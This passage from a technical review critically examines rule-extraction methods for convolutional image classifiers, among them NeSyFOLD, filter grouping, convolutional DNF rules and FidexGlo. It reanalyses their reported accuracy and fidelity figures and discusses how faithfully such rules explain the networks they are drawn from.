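NeSyFOLD's improvement in fidelity over ERIC is smaller than the paper's averages suggest. The paper lists 70% for ERIC and 78% for NeSyFOLD, but ERIC's average leaves out the two data sets for which it has no published fidelity, and NeSyFOLD did well on both. On the five data sets with figures for both methods, ERIC averages 70% and NeSyFOLD averages 73%, or 77% with elite training.

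The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of FOLD-SE-M. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues copied its results from earlier papers. For the road scenes, Townsend and colleagues had trained their networks from scratch, and the filter thresholds differed too. Rule-set size slightly favors NeSyFOLD as a measure. Each of ERIC's rules is complete because it contains every test on one path through a tree. In NeSyFOLD's ordered list, the tenth rule applies only if the first nine have failed, and rule-set size excludes those conditions.

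#### More classes

The gap between the rules and the network grew as the researchers added indoor scenes. Without elite training, it was 5 percentage points for two scenes, 10 for three, 21 for five and 28 for ten. Padalkar and colleagues explain that more classes need more filters, and binarising each filter loses information. They also suggest that the ten scenes have fewer distinct edges, but did not measure this.

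The number of classes doesn't fully explain how well the rules work, because they did far better on 43 traffic signs than on ten room scenes. Signs are designed to look different from one another, whereas the scenes include both "office" and "home office". Recognizing a scene may depend on how strongly many filters respond, and a few true-or-false values preserve little of that information.

Padalkar and colleagues got the 42% for ten scenes with rules learned only from the 10% of images in each class that the network classified most confidently. In *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Padalkar and Gupta (2023) ran NeSyFOLD on the full training set. FOLD-SE-M found no rules in two of the five runs, and the average accuracy was 20%. If the failed runs counted as zero, the other three averaged about 33%.

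### Grouping similar filters

Padalkar and Gupta's method, NeSyFOLD-G, groups filters that respond in the same places. For each filter, it takes the ten images with the highest norms and compares the filter's maps with those of every other filter, using cosine similarity. This measure doesn't depend on the strength of a response, so the maps (0, 9, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 0) have a similarity of 1, while (0, 9, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 9, 0) have a similarity of 0. Filters with an average similarity above 0.8 join its group, and the method binarises the average of the group's norms. Every filter has its own group, so the groups can overlap.

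For bathrooms and bedrooms, grouping cut the rule set from 28 conditions to 11 and raised accuracy from 92% to 93%. For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, it cut the conditions from 49 to 31 and raised accuracy from 84% to 86%. For five indoor scenes, it cut them from 131 to 83 and raised accuracy from 64% to 65%. Rule sets also shrank for roads, traffic signs and handwritten digits, although accuracy on the digits fell by one point. On ten indoor scenes, grouping raised average accuracy from 20% to 30% but made the average rule set larger, partly because one run in five produced no rules, compared with two in five without grouping.

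Some of the reduction in size comes from counting a group of several filters as one condition. Grouping by position can also combine different concepts. For example, a bed filter and a pillow filter might respond in the same part of most bedroom images, and their average could then be high for a pillow on a sofa.

### Training filters for the rules

Grouping and elite training still leave the filters with continuous activations that the method has to binarise afterwards. Padalkar and colleagues changed this in 2025 with a loss that pushes filters towards 0 or 1 during training. They assign a few filters to each class, five for most data sets and 20 for the larger ones. The target for these filters is 1 on images of that class, and the target for all other filters is 0. The method subtracts the filter's threshold from its norm, and the sigmoid function

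1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

turns the difference *x* into a value between 0 and 1. A difference of 3 gives 0.95 and a difference of −3 gives 0.05. Training penalises the distance from the target in addition to the usual classification error. At the end, the method only has to round the values.

The table gives averages over the same seven data sets.

| Training | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Rule-set size |
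|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite training | 90% | 78% | 80% | 36 |
| New loss, filters chosen halfway through training | 90% | 77% | 79% | 30 |
| New loss, most active filters chosen at the start | 89% | 86% | 87% | 24 |
| New loss, filters chosen at random | 90% | 87% | 87% | 17 |
| New loss only, filters chosen at random | 26% | 79% | 24% | 14 |

Choosing the filters at random worked best. The rules then scored within three percentage points of the network on average, although they trailed it by eight points on ten indoor scenes (61% compared with 69%) and by ten points on five indoor scenes (75% compared with 85%).

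In the last row, the researchers dropped the classification error. The network's output was then no better than guessing, but the rules were 79% accurate. That accuracy cannot have come from the network's predictions, so FOLD-SE-M must have learned from the true labels, whereas ERIC learns from the predictions. Padalkar and colleagues rightly call the result a stand-alone model that does not follow the network.

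The short rules also explain less than they appear to. The new loss trains a filter assigned to bedrooms to be active in every bedroom, whatever is in the room. If this succeeds, "if filter 295 is active, then bedroom" is an accurate rule, but it doesn't explain how the filter recognizes a bedroom. On traffic signs, the best version needed an average of 43 conditions for 43 classes, or about one per class, as we would expect if the filters had become class detectors.

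Padalkar and colleagues argue that the filters still learn meaningful concepts. In the images they examined, the main bedroom filter responded to beds and the main bathroom filter to toilets and sinks. That is encouraging, but they showed only the three images that activated each filter most strongly. Photographs of bedrooms without a visible bed, or of beds in a shop, would be a better test.

As an alternative to rules about single filters, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, put a decision tree on top of convolutional layers. Each test in the tree compares a weighted sum of a few features with a threshold, so it can take into account how strongly each feature responds. Such a test is harder to read than "the bed filter is active", and someone must still work out what each feature means.

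### Filters with several meanings

Xie, Sarker and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, describe a filter that would be hard to name. They traced its activations in photographs of cats back to the pixels that caused them. In one photograph, the filter responded to the cat's face or fur. In another, it responded to nothing on the cat, and in a third it was unclear what it responded to.

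Padalkar and colleagues allow several names in a label because a filter can represent several concepts, and they cite Xie and colleagues as evidence. But Xie and colleagues also argue that one concept can be spread over several filters, and longer labels don't help with that. To measure how well a network recognises an object, they searched for a set of filters whose combined response covered the object and little else, and scored the match from 0 to 1. They started with the best filter and kept adding the one that raised the score most, until the gain was no more than 0.01. In one photograph, the bed scored 0.80 and the stairs 0.23. The average over 370 kinds of object was 0.32, so even combinations of filters usually matched an object's outline poorly.

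The scores were also only weakly related to the network's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.19 between average recognition and accuracy across 16 kinds of scene. Accuracy correlated negatively with recognition of objects common to many scenes (−0.53) and positively with recognition of more distinctive objects (0.45). Xie and colleagues chose the cut-offs between common and distinctive objects that gave the strongest combined result, so both correlations are probably overstated.

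One of Padalkar and Gupta's rule sets uses filter groups labelled "wall1" and "wall3" to identify bathrooms, although walls appeared in 15 of the 16 kinds of scene and so should help little in telling them apart. They suspect that these groups detect tiles, which the people who marked the photographs had labelled simply as wall. If so, the labels omit the only informative detail. Padalkar and Gupta also could not tell whether the group labelled "cabinet4_wall5" responds to cabinets and walls separately or only to places where they meet.

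Such a label can make a justification wrong even when the program applies its rules correctly. Suppose the filter named "sink" also responds to striped bedspreads. In a bedroom with a striped bedspread, the rule "if bed and pillow and not sink, then bedroom" would fail, and the justification would include a sink though the photograph shows none. If the filter responded to bedspreads only in rare images, the ten photographs used to name it might not include any of them.

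Later work tries to separate the meanings before learning rules. Sawant and Krejčí describe sparse autoencoders, which convert a layer's entangled activations into features that are easier to interpret. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, drew on this idea to extend rule extraction to transformers. Transformers have no filters to use as ready-made concept detectors, so they added a sparse layer whose units are each meant to represent one concept. The same layer could be added to a convolutional network, but people would still have to test what its units respond to.

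### Whether replacing the layers answers Rudin

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to surrogates in principle. Any surrogate used alongside a black box must be wrong on some inputs, because a surrogate that matched the black box on every input could replace it. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

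The argument holds only if the surrogate is readable. Preto and Finger's formulas match a network exactly, but if nobody can understand them, the network is still a black box. The missing 10% is also less of a problem for single predictions than Rudin suggests, because anyone can run both models on the same image and discard the explanation if they disagree.

A surrogate can also agree with a model's predictions without showing how the model makes them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts from age and criminal history whether a person will be arrested again. Both inputs are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate based on race could match many of the predictions and give race as the reason, although the model never used race directly.

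NeSyFOLD avoids this problem for the layers it removes because the rules make the decision. For example, the program might classify an image as "bedroom" by checking that the bed and pillow filters are active and the sink filter is not, so deleting one of these conditions changes the classifier. Padalkar and colleagues also suggest adding classes by hand, with rules such as "if sand and water, then beach", but they have not tested this.

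Replacing the dense layers with rules lowers accuracy, but in the 2025 results the average loss was only three points, which partly supports Rudin's view that interpretable models need not be less accurate. The replacement also produces a different classifier. On ten indoor scenes, the elite version of NeSyFOLD agreed with the original network on only 49% of images, so its rules explain little about why the original network made its decisions.

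Even when rules make the decision themselves, they can mislead readers about which conditions mattered. *No silver bullet* points out that explanations read directly from interpretable models can contain many redundant conditions. Suppose the first rule in a list is "if stove, then kitchen" and the second is "if bed and not stove, then bedroom". The second rule is tried only when the stove filter is inactive, so "not stove" is redundant. For decision trees and ordered lists, a program can efficiently find a set of conditions that guarantees the answer and contains no redundant conditions.

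A larger limit is that the rules explain only what happens after the convolutional layers. In VGG16, 13 layers with about 15 million weights determine whether the bed filter is active, and NeSyFOLD does not explain any of them. Suppose a network trained on X-rays from two hospitals has a filter that responds to one hospital's metal marker. The rule "If filter 12 is active, then pneumonia" could describe the program's decision exactly. But if the marker lay near the patient's shoulder, automatic labelling might name the filter "shoulder", and the justification would then cite the shoulder instead of the marker. Covering the marker and checking whether the filter switched off would expose this shortcut.

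## Rules over pixels and image patches

The usefulness of a rule such as "if bed and pillow, then bedroom" depends on how well its filters are named. Some researchers avoid names by writing conditions about the image itself. The simplest conditions are about single pixels, for example "if pixel 311 is brighter than 0.4 and pixel 520 is darker than 0.1, then the digit is 7". Anyone can check this rule on an image, but it doesn't show why those two pixels matter. It also fails if the digit moves slightly. A 3 × 3 pixel pattern fits into a 28 × 28 pixel image in 26 × 26 = 676 places, so a rule set tied to fixed pixels would need 676 versions of one rule to find the pattern anywhere.

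### Rules that slide like filters

In *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*, Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2021) extract rules that slide across the image as filters do. They train a network whose units are either on or off, although its weights can be fractions. The input also has to be on or off, so they dither each image, using black and white dots to imitate shades of grey.

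Each filter then has only on/off inputs and an on/off output, which a logical formula can describe. Burkhardt and colleagues use a k-term DNF (disjunctive normal form), a list of up to *k* alternatives, or terms, each made of literals joined by "and". Suppose we number the nine pixels under a 3 by 3 filter row by row:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
| x₇ | x₈ | x₉ |

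Their example is a rule with two terms:

(x₆ and not x₈) or x₉.

With white pixels as 1 and black pixels as 0, a 3×3 filter might have weights of 1 for x₆ (right of the middle row), −1 for x₈ (middle of the bottom row), 2 for x₉ (bottom right) and 0 for the rest, and become active when the weighted sum exceeds 0. This filter is active exactly when x₆ is white and x₈ is black, or when x₉ is white. The variables stand for positions under the filter, so the rule holds wherever the filter is. No term can have more than nine literals, however large the image is.

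A stochastic local search finds the formula. It starts with a random formula and repeatedly picks an example that the current formula misclassifies. If the formula is false but the filter is active, the search removes literals from a term. For instance, the rule above is false for a patch in which x₆ and x₈ are white and x₉ is black. If the filter is active there, the search can delete "not x₈", which leaves "x₆ or x₉". If the formula is true but the filter is inactive, the search adds a literal to a term that covers the patch. Some of these choices are random. The search keeps the formula with the fewest errors on separate validation data.

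A filter with nine on/off inputs doesn't strictly need a search, because it has only 2⁹ = 512 possible patches. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (2023) limits filters to nine inputs so that it can list the output for every combination, then converts the list into the shortest formula that matches it exactly. But a 5 by 5 filter has about 34 million possible patches, and filters in later layers have more inputs because they cover several maps at once. The search by Burkhardt and colleagues can handle such filters, but its formulas may only approximate them.

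### Extraction from the units or from the answers

Burkhardt and colleagues tested their method on MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothes and CIFAR-10. The networks had two convolutional layers, a pooling layer and a dense layer, and had to separate one category from the other nine. Half the images belonged to that category, so a rule that always gave the same answer would be right half the time.

They extracted up to 40 terms for every filter and for the dense layer. For comparison, they ran the same search directly on the images and the network's answers, treating the network as a black box. The layered rules matched the network's answers more closely on all three data sets, including when a decision tree learner replaced the search.

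It is less clear when the layered method helps most. The published paper reports the largest advantage on CIFAR-10, the hardest data set. In their 2020 preprint, however, Burkhardt and colleagues found only a slight advantage there and suggested that poorly performing networks are harder to imitate. The advantage also mostly disappeared when they measured accuracy on the true labels. By that measure, the two kinds of rules were about equally accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and both were significantly less accurate than the network on all three data sets.

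The layered rules had a clear advantage in accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST when the task was reversed, for example to recognise everything that is not a 1. One likely reason is the limit on terms. The opposite of "(a and b) or (c and d)" is

(not a and not c) or (not a and not d) or (not b and not c) or (not b and not d),

so two terms become four. With 40 terms of two literals each, the opposite could need up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. The layered method may avoid much of this because it has to reverse only its last formula.

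The layered method fits each formula to the network's own activations, using the outputs of earlier formulas as inputs. Later formulas can therefore compensate for earlier mistakes. This helps the formulas as a whole imitate the network, but a formula that corrects such mistakes no longer describes its own filter accurately. Odense and d'Avila Garcez avoided this by taking every input from the network itself.

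#### Pictures of the rules

A convolutional rule can be drawn as one small image per term, with white for pixels that must be on, black for pixels that must be off and grey for the rest. If the rule has few terms, the drawings often highlight a single pixel. Burkhardt and colleagues add the drawings together when there are many terms, and the result looks like a blurred digit or item of clothing.

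However, the filter behind these pictures was as large as the whole image, so it could not slide. Its rule was therefore an ordinary pixel rule with up to 784 literals per term. Smaller filters gave no interpretable pictures on MNIST, so the experiment does not show that short convolutional rules are readable. At 300 terms, some pictures also include terms from the random starting formula that the search never improved. These can remain because a long random conjunction is almost never true, so it hardly affects the rule's output.

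Burkhardt and colleagues acknowledge that, on real data, their formulas are too large to inspect by eye. Like Preto and Finger, they see more promise in verification by computer. But a proof about the formulas would apply to the network only if the formulas matched it exactly.

### Thresholds on filters and pixels

Guido Bologna's group in Geneva keeps shades of grey but rounds them. If a network's first layer rounds every pixel down to 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, for example, the network cannot distinguish a brightness of 0.3 from one of 0.4. Its answer can change only when a pixel crosses 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so a rule extractor only has to choose among these known thresholds.

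Bologna and Fossati (2020), in *A Two-Step Rule-Extraction Technique for a CNN*, add such rounding to an already trained network, starting with the activations that enter its dense layers. With 100 levels, accuracy on MNIST hardly changes (99.36% compared with 99.39%). The first set of rules, which is about these activations, has 1,570 rules with an average of 11.6 conditions each. Its fidelity to the rounded network is 98.27%.

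For each of these rules, a second network predicts whether an image satisfies it. This network approximates the convolutional layers and rounds the pixels, and the method extracts pixel rules from it. The most widely applicable filter rule, for the digit 1, needed 157 pixel rules, and three others needed 124, 204 and 218. DeepRED's rule sets grow in the same way. Bologna and Fossati give no fidelity for the pixel rules.

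The researchers also applied the method to photographs of skin lesions, shrunk from 224 by 224 colour pixels to 28 by 28 grey ones. One rule for "benign" used pixels in the top left corner, far from the lesion. When the researchers checked the training images, they found that many benign cases were grey or dark there, perhaps because of how the photographs were taken. The network may therefore have learned a shortcut that nobody had been looking for. To confirm this, the researchers would have to brighten only that corner and see whether the network's answer changed.

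#### FidexGlo

*Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) extracts pixel rules in one step from networks with a rounding layer directly after the input. Fidex explains a single image by starting with an empty rule and repeatedly adding the threshold that most improves agreement with the network, until the network gives the same answer on every training image the rule covers. FidexGlo runs Fidex on every training image, then selects rules, starting with those that cover the most images, until the selected rules cover every training image.

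They tested it on MNIST, on faces that were happy or not, and on photographs of walls with or without cracks. The table gives averages over ten networks.

| Images | Network's accuracy | Fidelity | Rules' accuracy | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 99.43% | 96.43% | 96.09% | 6,082 | 5.5 |
| MNIST, VGG | 99.47% | 96.40% | 96.10% | 6,064 | 5.6 |
| Faces, VGG | 90.81% | 93.06% | 86.21% | 6,765 | 4.4 |
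| Cracks, VGG | 99.86% | 99.30% | 99.21% | 1,104 | 14.2 |

The individual rules are short, but the small MNIST network needs about 33,000 conditions in total. Some rules apply widely, such as one for the digit 1 that covers 1,426 training images and 242 test images, and classifies all 242 correctly. The illustrated rules for happy faces cover only about 30 training images each. Their conditions often fall on the teeth or the corners of the mouth, which makes sense for a smile. Many crack rules require a dark pixel near the centre and bright ones elsewhere.

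The exact pixels in a rule don't mean much, partly because Fidex saves time by ignoring a random selection of pixels and thresholds at each step. For the crack images, it skipped 95% of the pixels and 95% of the thresholds for the rest, so it considered only about one threshold in 400. A condition may therefore use one pixel rather than its neighbour by chance. A pixel can also predict the network's answer without influencing it, as can the filters in ERIC's trees.

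### Rules over patches

In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) replace most single pixels in the rules with patches. They train a small dense network to classify an image from one patch and its position. A 28 by 28 image has 484 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels, so with ten digits the network produces 4,840 probabilities per image. A second network, built around VGG-16, receives these probabilities together with the image. FidexGlo then extracts rules from the second network, with conditions on patch probabilities and single pixels.

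One rule for the digit 9 requires three patches around the loop to look like parts of a 9. An 8 could satisfy all three conditions, so the rule also requires a patch near the bottom to have a low probability of being part of an 8. This is much closer than a list of pixels to a reason a person might give. Other rules are harder to follow. One rule for trucks, which covers only seven training images, includes conditions on the probability of a frog and of a ship.

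| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from single patches | 51.23% | 33.47% | 75.29% |
| Accuracy of the second network | 99.61% | 92.65% | 92.46% |
| Fidelity | 99.05% | 76.55% | 91.49% |
| Rules' accuracy | 98.82% | 72.79% | 86.21% |
| Rules | 1,825 | 22,233 | 7,277 |
| Conditions per rule | 3.18 | 3.98 | 3.75 |
| Test images without a rule | 2.13% | 24.42% | 16.01% |

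On MNIST, patches produced fewer and shorter rules than pixels did. On CIFAR-10, there was almost one rule for every two training images, so the rules summarise very little.

The fidelity figures are also too high, because Boutay and colleagues count an image without a rule as agreement with the network. For CIFAR-10, fidelity was 76.55%, but this includes the 24.42% of test images to which no rule applied. The rules agreed with the network on the remaining 52.13% of test images, which is 69% of the images with at least one rule (52.13 / 75.58). The same calculation gives 90% for faces and 99% for MNIST. Fidelity could be raised further because, when rules for different classes apply to one image, FidexGlo keeps those that match the network's answer, which a person with only the rules could not do.

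The patch network for faces is also suspect. Of the 7,178 test images, 5,404 show faces that are not happy, so always answering "not happy" gives an accuracy of 75.29%, exactly what the patch network achieved. Its probabilities may still vary usefully from patch to patch, but its accuracy is no evidence that it recognises smiles. Even on digits, a condition such as "this patch is at least 68% likely to belong to a 0" relies on a dense network that nobody has explained.

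### Which network the rules explain

Except for Bologna and Fossati's method, these techniques require a specially built network. This is not a problem if people then use that network to make decisions. A rounding layer with 255 levels barely changes an image whose pixels have 256 possible values. The on/off networks of Burkhardt and colleagues differ much more from a standard network, and the researchers suspect that dithering contributed to the networks' poor results on CIFAR-10.

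But as with the networks that González and colleagues retrained, the rules may not explain an ordinary network already in use, even if it is as accurate as the network they came from. On CIFAR-10, the second network of Boutay and colleagues was 92.65% accurate, and ordinary VGG-16 networks averaged 92.87%. Two networks with these accuracies could disagree on up to 7.35 + 7.13 = 14.48% of images if their errors fell on different ones. Boutay and colleagues do not report how often their network disagreed with the ordinary ones.

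The patch probabilities did not make the second network more accurate than VGG-16 alone, so it might largely ignore them and rely on the whole image, which it also receives. Patch rules could still predict its answers, because the patches come from the same image. Researchers could test this by replacing the patch probabilities with those of a different image while keeping the whole image unchanged. If the answers stayed the same, the patch rules would not describe how the network reaches them.

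### Fidelity on unusual inputs

The fidelity figures above come from test images that resemble the training images, and evidence from other kinds of models suggests that they may not hold for images that don't. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found that transformers with simplified internal representations behaved like the originals on familiar data, but less so on unfamiliar data, such as new programming languages. In *Faithful to What?*, a linear surrogate for a network trained on Californian housing data had a fidelity score of about 0.65 on ordinary data, but 0.289 on data from the low-income end.

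In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) treat a network as a black box and evolve rule sets to imitate it. Their method starts with 100 rule sets, favours those that agree most with the network, and combines and randomly alters them over 200 generations. A second version also favours rule sets with fewer conditions. The researchers tested the method on small dense networks and three tables of medical data, not on images. They leave convolutional networks for future work.

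Each network was trained on cases with typical values, and cases with extreme values were set aside. On the breast cancer data, with 80% of cases counted as typical, the network was 100% accurate on typical test cases and the rules were 94.7% accurate, so fidelity was also 94.7%. On extreme cases, the network's accuracy fell to 75.9% and the rules' accuracy fell to 90.9%. The network and the rules must have disagreed on at least 15% of those cases, so fidelity was at most 85%.

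The rules were more accurate than the network, which Kodavanti and colleagues present as a strength. That is a strength in a classifier, but the rules failed to explain the network where it made most of its mistakes. Rules from the version that favours short rule sets averaged only 1.5 conditions and were 92.5% accurate on the extreme cases, so they disagreed with the network on at least 16.6% of those cases.

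The method can also work without the original data, by generating random inputs and using the network to label them. On the extreme breast cancer cases, this lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 86.7%. The researchers suggest that these rules follow the network more closely in regions where it had little training data and is often wrong. If so, the lower accuracy could reflect higher fidelity, but they do not report fidelity separately. The approach would be hard to apply to images, because choosing every pixel at random produces static rather than a digit or a face.

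Images need more deliberate changes. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends testing an explanation on data that preserve the supposed mechanism but break competing shortcuts. To test the pixel rules, researchers could shift each digit two pixels sideways. The network would probably still recognise the digit, but parts of the stroke would now cover pixels that the rule requires to be dark. Convolutional rules should be less sensitive to the shift, at least until the dense layer, where positions are fixed again.

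Such a test would need a stricter measure of fidelity than the one Boutay and colleagues use, which counts an image as agreement whenever no rule applies to it. Unusual images are likely to satisfy fewer rules, and if no rule applied to any of them, fidelity would be 100%.
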